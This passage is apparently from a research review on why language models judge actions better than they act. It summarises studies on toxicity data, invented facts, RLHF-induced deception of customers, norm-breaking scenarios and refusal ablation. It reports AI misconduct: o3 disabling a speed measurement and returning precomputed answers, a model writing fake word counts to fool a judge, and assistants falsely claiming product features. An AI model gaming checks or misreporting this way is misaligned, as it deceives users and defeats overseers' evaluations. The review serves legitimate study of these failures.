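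To see how a judge can fail, suppose the model being judged can produce any whole number, positive or negative. If the true rule is "−5 and above", the model makes errors, so the judge must eventually report them. The next example can then be −6. Now the rule may be "−6 and above", so the judge must eventually report errors again, and then −7 can appear. If this goes on forever, every whole number appears as a valid example, which means the judge kept reporting errors when the model never made any.

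Karbasi and colleagues prove that if the judge sees every text labelled as valid or invalid, it can succeed for any list of the kind that Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied. In the example, the judge can report no errors until it meets a number that is labelled "invalid" and that the model would produce. If there is such a number, the judge will eventually find it.

Training on valid examples alone therefore favours writing over judging, so it doesn't explain why a model would judge better than it writes. Such a model may have learned from labelled errors, which are common in reviews and corrections. For example, a forum user who explains why someone's sums don't add up is labelling those sums as wrong.

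The theory is only a loose guide to real models, because it makes writing unusually easy and judging unusually hard. The writer in the theory can stick to a narrow range of safe texts, like the learner that keeps counting upwards, whereas a chatbot has to say something useful to the café owner. The judge in the theory has to be right about everything a model could ever produce, but a chatbot's verdicts can be useful if most of them are right.

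### Removing and adding toxic text

The best experimental evidence on how pretraining text affects both abilities comes from research on toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The text came from two large collections, C4, which is drawn from a web crawl, and the Pile, which also includes books, academic papers, code and chat logs. They removed a different part of the text for each model. One automatic classifier scored documents for toxicity, such as insults, threats and profanity. Another scored them for quality, meaning how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites.

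Longpre and colleagues measured how much toxic text the models produced by drawing at least 25 continuations for each prompt and scoring them with the toxicity classifier. They measured detection by training each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then testing how reliably it scored toxic texts above harmless ones. The table shows the average percentage change relative to a model trained on the whole collection.

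| Text removed | Text left | Detection of toxicity | Production of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: most toxic (strictest filter) | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4: least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| C4: lowest quality (strictest filter) | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% |
| C4: highest quality | 73% | −0.9% | +9.7% |
| The Pile: most toxic (strictest filter) | 60% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
| The Pile: books | 93% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
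| The Pile: chat logs, emails, subtitles and similar | 99% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| The Pile: code, maths and technical questions | 81% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

Removing toxic text reduced both production and detection, as Jurafsky and Martin's textbook notes. With the strictest filter on C4, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. On the hardest detection test, the score fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing low-quality text made the models slightly better at detection but more toxic. (One caption in the paper says that it made detection worse, but the paper's own scores and main text show an improvement.)

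Removing toxic text from the training data made the models' writing less toxic but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. If good writing means avoiding toxicity, this narrows the gap. Removing the least toxic text had the opposite effects. These results suggest that the same text can teach a model both to commit a fault and to recognise it, a cause that neither version of the explanation includes. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of gushing sales copy may produce more flattery and also be better at spotting it.

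The detection scores don't measure how well the models could judge straight after pretraining, because each model had extra training on labelled examples. That training probably made up for some of what the filters had removed, so the filters may have harmed the pretrained models' judgement more than the table suggests.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested detection without that extra training. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on C4 and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the posts from 0% to 25% of the text. They then asked the models whether passages were toxic, giving four solved examples in the prompt. Models trained on more 4chan text did better.

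The models' output also became more toxic. On one set of prompts, its average toxicity rose from 41.4 to 49.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, when 4chan made up 10% of the training text. But the effect reversed after post-training on pairs of better and worse replies. The model trained partly on 4chan then scored 27.5, while the one trained only on C4 scored 38.9. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. If so, text that widens the gap in a base model could help developers narrow it later.

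Neither experiment isolates the effect of criticism. 4chan users insult people, but they also argue about one another's posts, so the models may have learned from the abuse, from people's reactions to it, or from both. We found no experiment that removed reviews, corrections and moral commentary from pretraining text and then measured both judging and writing.

The closest tests are two of the removals in the table above. One took out chat logs, emails, subtitles and posts from Hacker News, a discussion site. The other took out code, mathematics and Stack Exchange, where people answer and correct one another's questions. Both barely changed toxicity detection. This is only weak evidence against the critique version, because the web pages left in the Pile still contained plenty of reviews and arguments. Recognising an insult may also depend less on having read criticism than recognising a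 bad business plan does.

A proper test would need three copies of a model. One would be trained on all the text, one on everything except criticism, and one on everything except an equal amount of ordinary writing about the same subjects. Each would write and judge replies to business plans. If criticism teaches judging directly, the copy trained without it should be the worst judge but write about as well as the copy trained without the ordinary writing. Removing only the criticism would be hard, because reviews often quote what they criticise, and deleting them would also delete those examples of the fault.

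### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues tested the exposure version much more directly. Researchers can rarely tell how often a real fact appears in a model's training text, so the team invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact in different words and trained eight models on them. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion weights and one with 11 to 14 billion.

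The training sentences contained no questions and no criticism. After each pass through them, Davidson and colleagues asked the models to name the cure for the disease and to judge whether a given answer was right. True and false answers counted equally towards the judging score, so guessing would score 50%. They asked both "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?" about each answer, so that a habit of saying yes wouldn't raise the score.

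All eight models learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. At one stage, they could judge well above chance while producing almost no right answers. With more training, their answers caught up and the gap usually closed, sooner in the larger models, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the gap.

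Recognition may come first for the same reason that a model could pick out Hamiltonian cycles without being able to write any. A few sentences can make the name Hoibalbali far more likely. That may be enough for the model to recognise the name, even though it is still too unlikely for the model to produce.

The judging test may also have been fairly easy. The paper's example of a false statement is that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could reject that because the two names never appeared together in its training text, or because it had already learned how doctors treat malaria. Choosing between two invented cures for the same invented disease would have been a harder test.

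Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their judgments got worse more slowly and then levelled off. Larger models kept more of their ability to judge, as did models that had trained on the invented facts for longer. A gap between judging and answering can therefore reopen even after a model has learned to answer correctly.

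In a third experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. The models began to give the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong. Karbasi and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect this weakness, because correct examples alone don't show a model what to reject.

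These experiments show that a gap can appear without any critical text, but they don't show where the ability to judge comes from. All eight models had already been through pretraining and post-training, so they could answer yes-or-no questions before they were trained on the invented facts. They may well have learned to do this from corrections and reviews. The training sentences were also short and clear, while most facts in pretraining text are buried in longer passages.

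Davidson and colleagues use their results to explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia. They suggest that the models had been trained on enough text about those facts to answer the questions as well as they could judge answers. That can't be the full explanation, because the best of those models answered only 41% of the questions correctly.

### Facts that the web covers well or badly

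The same paper looks for this pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using real facts from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked the models for closing values of the S&P 500, a stock market index that the press covers heavily, scores of professional basketball games, which get less coverage, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. They also asked the models to judge true values and slightly altered ones, such as basketball scores that were off by up to ten points.

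For the oldest events, the models often could neither give the answer nor judge it. For somewhat later events they could judge but not answer, and for recent ones they could do both. They reached each stage earliest for the stock index, and never fully reached the last stage for the lottery. The exposure version predicts this pattern, if newer and more popular subjects have more text about them.

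Basketball games from 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two fans disagreed about a score, one of them was right, and they asked the model about both versions, then on these figures it would accept only the true score about 70% of the time, only the false one about 2%, both 10% and neither 18%.

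The gap remains after correcting for lucky guesses. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and 12% of false ones. Subtracting the second figure from the first, as before, gives a judging score of 68 points, 18 more than the 50% of games it answered correctly. But the sample included only 50 games a year, so chance could easily shift the difference by ten points.

Applying the same correction to all the years and all three subjects together removes the gap. The table gives the averages for the largest model in each family and for two smaller models, each trained to imitate a larger one (distillation).

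| Model | Right answers given | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Judging, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

Davidson and colleagues report that distillation widens the gap, but guessing could explain this result. Before the correction, the gap grows from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 39 in its smallest version, and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini family. After the correction, none of the six models judges more than two points better than it answers, and the smallest GPT model does much worse than guessing.

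An average of zero doesn't rule out a gap on some facts. Since GPT 5.4 judged answers about the 2013 games more accurately than it answered questions about them, its corrected verdicts must have been worse than its answers on some other facts. The exposure version predicts a gap only in the middle stage, so averaging over every stage is a poor test of it. A better test would correct the verdicts for each year and subject separately and check whether the gap still rises and then falls as coverage increases.

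Some of the missing answers were refusals, which counted as failures to answer. GPT 5.4 nano refused most of the questions about less covered subjects, but no model ever refused to give a verdict. Post-training probably taught the models when to decline. Counting only the questions a model tried to answer would show how much refusals add to the gap, although those questions might also be easier.

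Letting the models reason for longer barely changed how many answers they got right, which makes sense because a model can't work out a basketball score it doesn't remember. But it did change their verdicts on whether statements were true. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 mini went from accepting 71% of true statements to accepting 91%, but from rejecting 54% of false ones to rejecting only 43%. The smallest Gemini model became less inclined to accept statements. In the two largest models, the corrected judging score rose by about five points, to about six points above the share of right answers.

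Reasoning can also lead a model to judge a statement by the kind of question it appears in, and that judgment doesn't show what the model remembers. When asked about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it couldn't look up the numbers, then accepted them, reasoning that statements in prompts like that one are often accurate.

The researchers also used the weekly American chart of popular songs to test whether models keep accepting old answers. They asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. Models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten. This resembles how the models kept accepting old answers about invented facts, but here they may have mixed up the dates. Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to accept a song from a later week as one from an earlier week,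 which fits confusion over dates better than failure to drop an old answer. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept a song from an earlier week.

Accepting outdated answers would matter more in medicine. If doctors lower the maximum safe dose of a drug and a model reads many pages that give the new dose, it may write the new dose in its own advice but still approve a reply that recommends the old one. Its generation would then be better than its evaluation, and using it to check other advice could let a dangerous dose through. Training on pages that explicitly call the old dose unsafe might prevent this.

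Researchers could use Davidson and colleagues' set-up to test whether corrections teach a model to judge answers. After changing an invented fact, they could train one copy of a model only on sentences giving the new answer, and a second copy on those sentences plus others saying that the old answer is wrong. If only the second copy learned to reject the old answer, that would be direct evidence that corrections teach judging. This test would take far less compute than pretraining a model on text without any criticism.

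## Comparing models before and after post-training

Pretraining exposes a model to examples of people acting and of people judging actions, while post-training mostly trains how the model itself acts. For example, users' thumbs-up clicks reward its replies but not its judgments of those replies. The same weights produce both, so post-training could still change its judgments, but only as a side effect.

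How the gap changes depends on the size of that side effect. A model trained to praise users effusively might keep its old standards and judge its own replies dishonest. It might also learn to approve of such praise, in which case its replies get worse but no gap opens. Training can even close a gap, by improving a model's maths answers without changing how well it checks them. So post-training should widen the gap only where it rewards something that a good judge would condemn.

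One test is to score generation and evaluation on the same items at the end of pretraining and again after each later stage. If a gap between the two scores first appears after post-training, post-training caused it. However, a base model continues text instead of answering questions, so it needs a different kind of prompt from a chatbot, and the prompt can affect the result. A second test avoids this problem by comparing two models that started from the same base and went through different post-training. Their size and pretraining text are identical, so any difference between their gaps comes from the post-training.

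### Training on user satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. In this study, the training aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. Each model played a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted some feature, such as 5G, and could see only the prices. The assistant's notes showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

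| Assistant's notes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Notes don't mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Subtracting the last row from the first measures how much the truth affected the claim. That difference fell from 76 points to 30.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. After training, the model often claimed that a product had the feature even when it gave that a low probability. They conclude that training had made the model indifferent to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

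This resembles the café case because training a model to please customers made it mislead them. But the multiple-choice question was about the product, and a model that correctly answers that a phone lacks 5G might still rate the sales pitch as acceptable. To find out whether a model acts against its own judgment, a researcher has to ask it to evaluate the action.

### Acting and judging from the same menu

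Reblitz-Richardson did this with 248 short scenarios, each with two to four options. In one, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. Emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average this quarter. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the director has said the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can enter 38 minutes and note that staff filled in some hours by hand, enter 29 minutes by adjusting those hours, or ask for an extension.

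In the conduct test, the model reads "You are Dana" and replies with the letter of an option. In the judgement test, it reads the same facts about Dana in the third person and says which option she should choose. The two requests are separate, so the model can't see one answer while giving the other. Using the same options in both tests also rules out several earlier explanations, because the conduct test doesn't require a long reply and the judgement test isn't easier to guess. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged the honest entry to be right, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

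Each scenario also has a twin with the pressure removed. In the hospital twin, mundane details replace the bonus and the threatened jobs, and the options stay the same. If the model still breaks the norm more when acting than when judging, the bonus can't be the reason.

This table shows the average probability that OLMo-3 gave to the norm-breaking option in 136 scenarios.

| | Acting | Judging | Gap |
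|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Twin without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Comparing each scenario with its twin gives an excess of 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.086. The rounded figures in the table would give 0.06. So about two-thirds of the raw gap is present even when nobody's job is at stake.

Much of that remainder arises because the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, while the actor had to answer at once. When both replied with only a letter, the gap fell to 0.084 with pressure and 0.055 without, and the excess fell to 0.030. The choice of scenarios also inflates the raw gap, because it favoured cases where the model broke the norm. Reblitz-Richardson picked the 136 scenarios by looking at the model's actions and keeping those where it broke the norm in some attempts but not others, or broke it nearly every time against its own verdict.

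Unstable verdicts do not seem to explain the excess. If the model has no settled view, its verdict and its action will sometimes differ by chance, so removing scenarios with unstable verdicts should reduce an excess caused this way. But when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the scenarios where the model gave the same verdict on four different wordings, the excess rose to 0.079. Only 67 of the 136 scenarios passed that check, so this small model had no very firm judgement to act against in the other 69.

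Counting the model's most common choice in each scenario gives a more intuitive figure. By that count, OLMo-3 acted against its own verdict in 19% of the scenarios and 10% of the twins. These counts are noisier than the probabilities, and the interval for the difference extends to zero.

### Two recipes on one base model

Meta made the base model Llama-3.1-8B and post-trained it into a chatbot. Ai2 post-trained the same base model with its own recipe, Tulu 3. Reblitz-Richardson tested both post-trained models and three others on 586 scenarios. This time, Reblitz-Richardson did not select the scenarios by how any model had acted, and the models replied with only a letter in both roles.

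A model might show no gap because the test can't detect one. To check, Reblitz-Richardson also ran the scenarios with an operator instruction to take the norm-breaking option. Every model's actions changed substantially, as the last column shows.

| Model (post-training by) | Excess due to pressure | Excess in the most tempting scenarios | Gap when ordered to break the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) | 0.028 | 0.143 | 0.615 |
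| Tulu 3 on Llama-3.1-8B (Ai2) | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0.602 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct (Ai2) | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.497 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Alibaba) | −0.008 | 0.083 (uncertain) | 0.519 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, not reasoning (OpenAI) | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.501 |

Meta's version had an excess of 0.028, and Tulu 3 had an excess of 0.001. On the same scenarios, the difference was 0.027, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.037. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so the pretraining text can't explain the difference.

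An excess of 0.028 means that pressure moved the model's actions towards the norm-breaking option by 2.8 percentage points more than it moved its verdicts. This is small, but it is an average over hundreds of scenarios, many of which may not tempt the model at all. The third column covers only the scenarios that tempted each model most. Choosing scenarios this way creates some excess by itself, so Reblitz-Richardson made the same selection among the twins and subtracted the result. After this correction, Meta's version showed an excess of 14 points, and Tulu 3 still showed none. Qwen2.5 had only 47 tempting scenarios, too few to tell whether its excess was real.

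We can't tell from this comparison whether Meta's recipe created the gap or the base model already had one that Tulu 3's recipe removed. The recipes also differ in their training data, methods and chat formats, any of which could be responsible. Tulu 3 showed no gap even after its first stage, which suggests that the difference arises early in post-training.

### Following one model through its stages

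Ai2 publishes OLMo-3's intermediate versions, so the before-and-after test can be run on that model too. After pretraining, Ai2 trained it on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies (the direct method from the summary experiments), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade.

The excess due to pressure was already 0.015 after the first of these stages and 0.018 after the last. Training on pairs didn't increase it. Reinforcement learning added about 0.004, which could just reflect the model becoming more confident in all its choices.

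The gap without any pressure changed more. OLMo-3 favoured the norm-breaking option more when acting than when judging, by 0.021 after the first stage, 0.033 after training on preference pairs and 0.039 at the end. The increase from the preference pairs held up after a correction for the model's growing confidence, and it appeared again in Tulu 3, where it was 0.017. The final increase did not hold up. In both recipes, training on people's or models' preferences between replies made the model a little more inclined to take the advantageous option itself than to recommend it to someone else, even with nothing at stake. This may matter more than the effect of pressure in explaining why judgement outpaces conduct.

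It is harder to say whether any of this began in pretraining. The OLMo-3 base model had an excess of 0.017, almost the same as the finished chatbot. But it could only be tested with plain text to complete, without the markers that separate a user's message from a chatbot's reply. To check the effect of the format, Reblitz-Richardson tested the first post-trained version both ways on 310 scenarios without pressure. It leaned towards breaking the norm when acting by 0.033 in chat format, but leaned the other way by 0.019 in plain text. A researcher who had compared the base model with this version in plain text would have concluded that post-training made the model more careful. The similar figures for the base model and the finished chatbot could therefore be a coincidence, though they are a reason not to assume that post-training creates every gap of this kind.

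These results have other limits. A single author designed and ran the study. Four of the five models have 7 or 8 billion weights and the fifth has about 21 billion, so the results may not hold for much larger models. Two language models wrote the scenarios, so the temptations in them are the kind that language models generate. And each model's actions are compared only with its own judgments, so the 22 of 208 scenarios where OLMo-3 took the norm-breaking option and also judged it to be right don't count as gaps.

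### When the verdict follows the rule

If hurried actions are part of the problem, reasoning first should help. Reblitz-Richardson asked the two models with a gap to reason about what was at stake before acting, and compared this with asking them to restate the facts at the same length. Reasoning about the stakes lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 0.35 for Meta's Llama and by 0.077 for OLMo-3, which usually reached the length limit before it finished reasoning. The proportional reduction was about the same with and without pressure.

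In most of these scenarios, following the norm also did the least harm. Reblitz-Richardson wrote a separate set in which it didn't. In these, a written rule requires approval before acting, but waiting for approval causes a loss to someone who isn't present. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who will respond too late. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the person in 54% of the scenarios when it answered at once, and in 25% when it reasoned first. When it gave separate verdicts as a judge, its verdicts favored the action it had chosen after reasoning in 25 of the 31 cases where the comparison was clear.

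Reblitz-Richardson, the only person to review any of these scenarios, checked ten and chose to protect the person involved in nine. This suggests that the model's quick actions may have been better than its considered verdicts, though one person's view of ten scenarios is weak evidence.

### Judgement from pretraining, refusal from post-training

A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), looked inside the models for the source of each ability. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. Subtracting the average list for neutral texts from the average list for moral texts gives one direction, and doing the same with requests the model accepts and requests it refuses gives another. The cosine of two directions measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

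OLMo-3's moral directions formed early in pretraining. Their cosine similarity with the final pretrained version was 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The first stage of post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine similarity to 0.757, and the later stages left them there. Throughout, a simple classifier could still identify moral content from the network's activations with 100% accuracy.

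By contrast, post-training seems to have built refusal largely from scratch. The chatbot's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, about twice what chance would produce. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction, the model went from refusing 25% of the test requests to none. Its moral judgement barely changed, with scores of 0.73 and 0.75 for the two versions.

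Refusal also seems to use little of the model's information about morality. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the moral directions had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction that tracks harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions.

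This fits the idea that a model learns to judge from pretraining text and that post-training adds conduct. In OLMo-3, at least, developers could install or remove a behaviour without much effect on judgement. But the swapping experiment that distinguishes the two was conclusive only for this model, and in Llama refusal drew on much broader moral content. Refusing a harmful request is also only one kind of conduct. If every action depended on the same sense of harm, the gap in the menu scenarios should have been smallest where the tempting option hurt somebody. It wasn't, although the test could have detected only a large difference.

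### Models that disown what they did

Evidence from larger models is less controlled. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated on METR's programming tasks. One task was to write a fast program whose output would be compared with a known correct answer. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the part of the system that would have measured the program's true speed. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

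METR ran a version of the earlier test, naming the criterion in the writer's prompt, on o3. It added instructions to solve the task as intended and not to cheat, and found almost no effect. These instructions should have helped if o3 had cheated only because it hadn't considered what the user wanted. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

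METR suggests that post-training could be the cause. Its tasks probably resemble the environments where developers reward models for high scores more than those where they train models to follow users' wishes, and a model could learn a different habit in each. This is plausible, but METR didn't compare o3 with a version from before post-training. The ten-out-of-ten result also didn't hold on every task. On some others, o3 cheated and then reliably said that it had done what the user wanted, so its judgement was wrong too.

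In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar inconsistency in ordinary advice. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard questionnaire about ten human values, such as security and benevolence. They then asked the models to choose what to do in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts, where each option expressed a different value. The values a model endorsed in the questionnaire only weakly predicted its choices, with an average correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

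The same correlation was 0.41 for 47 people, so a low correlation in models may just mean that questionnaires predict choices poorly, rather than being an effect of post-training. The models' questionnaire answers also varied much more with the wording of the prompt than their choices did.

A second experiment gave four models the same options in two tasks. In the first, they picked the action that best fitted a given value, and in the second, they answered as a person who strongly held that value. They picked the right action 88.7% of the time on average in the first task and did slightly worse in the second. Gemini had the largest drop, at 3.9 points on average and 6.6 for the value of achievement. This is closer to comparing judging with acting, although the models were playing someone else rather than acting for themselves.

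Huang and colleagues didn't test base models or compare recipes, so they can't show where either difference comes from. All ten models made almost identical choices despite coming from ten developers, which is slight evidence against the importance of recipes. But recipes may matter in situations like those in *Principled Under Pressure*, which put the model under pressure to break a norm.

### When training one ability changes the other

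Several experiments show that post-training can change a model's judgement as well as its behaviour, so developers cannot assume that its judgement is still reliable after its behaviour has changed.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained six copies of the chatbot Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, each on a different kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice or insecure code. This narrow training made all six behave badly on unrelated subjects too. When the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each question, between 65% and 97% of those replies were harmful.

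Each copy chose which of two descriptions it resembled more, one of a cautious AI system and one of a harmful one. The copies trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice always chose the cautious one. The second group also tended not to identify their most harmful replies as their own. When the copy trained on insecure code was shown one of its very harmful replies beside a harmless alternative, it identified the harmful reply as its own only 14% of the time.

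So a change in behaviour carried over to self-description in three cases and hardly at all in the other three, though the starting model was the same. The reason is unclear. Describing oneself is also different from judging an action. When the copies rated how harmful replies were, including other models' replies, both groups rated harmless replies too harshly and harmful ones too leniently. Their judgement may have been damaged, but Weckauff and colleagues point out that any poor judge whose ratings drift towards the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern.

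Developers can also reward verdicts directly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model answered a request and then wrote a report on whether it had followed the instructions. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, and admitting a failure didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The requests set an exact number of words for each sentence, but the judge that gave both rewards was bad at counting. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the model's reports on its failures became more accurate, until nearly all of them were correct.

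The same training therefore made the model behave worse but report on its behavior more accurately. Barak and colleagues attribute this to the easiest way of earning each reward. Writing sentences of exactly the right length is hard, so cheating was an easier way to earn reward. Pointing to a sentence with the wrong number of words is easy, and even a weak judge can confirm it. The reports might be less reliable when a model is confused about what it did, since models in the researchers' tests admitted unintentional mistakes less often than deliberate ones.

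In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far training in solving maths problems carries over to checking solutions, and vice versa. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 chatbots, rewarding one copy for solving problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were correct. Each batch of solutions to judge had equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The table shows each copy's average score on six maths tests and its accuracy in checking another model's solutions.

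| Model size | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training on solving problems barely improved the smallest model's ability to check solutions and made the mid-sized model worse at it. We would expect this if rewarding generation affects evaluation only by accident. But the largest model improved at checking almost as much from practising solving as from practising checking, so the two skills don't always develop separately.

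In the other direction, models trained only to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the largest needed only about a quarter as many tokens to do it. But the gains from either kind of training may have been modest. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

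The improvement probably carries over because checking a maths solution often means working through the problem, so a model that practises checking also practises solving. Practice at judging honesty might likewise help a model write honestly if it didn't yet know what makes a reply dishonest. The café model already knows this, so rewarding it for correct verdicts would teach it very little.

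## Repeating the tests on larger models

Many of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 20 billion weights, because small models cost less to train and to look inside. A gap between evaluation and generation in a small model might close in a larger one, or it might persist for a different reason. Researchers can find out by repeating the tests on larger models, provided they know which kind of growth they are testing.

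### Four kinds of growth

Developers can make a model more capable in at least four ways. They can give the network more weights. They can also use more computing power for pretraining, and the amount needed depends on the amount of text as well as the number of weights. A common estimate is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so pretraining a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. Doubling the text doubles that total without adding weights. Developers can also do more reinforcement learning after pretraining. Finally, they can let the finished model write more reasoning before it answers, which doesn't change its weights.

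Size alone can be a poor guide to the gap between a model's evaluations and its generations. Song and colleagues tested three base models with 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-2 answered 11.6% correctly, Qwen-1.5 53.2% and Qwen-2 76.4%. When the models filtered their own answers using written reasoning and a score out of ten, the relative gaps were 0.4% for Llama-2, 5.5% for Qwen-1.5 and 13.7% for Qwen-2.

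The kinds of growth can also work against each other. Suppose a larger network lowers the chance of a slip at each token from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If slips are independent and the model never corrects them, the chance that a 500-token answer contains none rises from 61% to 95%. But if the model also starts writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the chance that the reasoning contains none is only 61%. Real reasoning models correct many of their slips, so longer reasoning often helps. But comparing a small model that answers at once with a large one that reasons first can't separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning.

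### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from the explanations, not published results. Each assumes that the other causes stay the same.

| Cause of the gap | Prediction for more capable models | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has an easier question | The raw gap shrinks, and matching the formats removes it at any size | A gap that remains in matched formats |
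| Sampling noise | The gap shrinks as models become surer of their answers | A gap that greedy decoding leaves unchanged |
| Judging takes a simpler rule | The gap closes on tasks the model has mastered and stays open on harder ones | No gap on hard tasks that the model has learned to check |
| The training text covers the subject thinly | The gap moves to rarer or newer facts | A gap that is just as large on well-covered facts |
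| Post-training changes conduct more than judgement | The gap depends on the recipe | Similar gaps under very different recipes |

The first prediction follows from the correction for guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing, its raw score is (1 − k)/2 higher on true-or-false judging than on writing. That gap is 25 points when k is 50% and 5 points when k is 90%. This is probably why the smaller, distilled models that Davidson and colleagues tested seemed to have wider gaps before the correction.

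A gap that shrinks as models grow could come from either an easier question or sampling noise, so researchers still have to match the formats and remove the noise at each model size. A simpler rule for checking and thin coverage of facts are also hard to tell apart, since both predict a gap on problems that are hard for the model. Of the two, only a simpler rule could keep a gap open on problems that need reasoning but no rare knowledge, such as a large Sudoku.

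The simpler-rule prediction also doesn't hold for models too weak to check a solution. These models have no gap, however much easier checking is in theory. As a model improves, a gap should open when it learns to check solutions and close when it learns to solve the task itself. A researcher who tested only one task might therefore see the gap grow or shrink, depending on how capable the chosen models were.

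For post-training, the cleanest test would keep the recipe fixed and change the model's size. The comparison of Meta's and Ai2's recipes kept the size fixed and changed the recipe, so it showed that the recipe matters but not whether size does too. A larger model might learn the rewarded behaviour more thoroughly, or it might be better at recognising when that behaviour is wrong.

### Critics of different sizes

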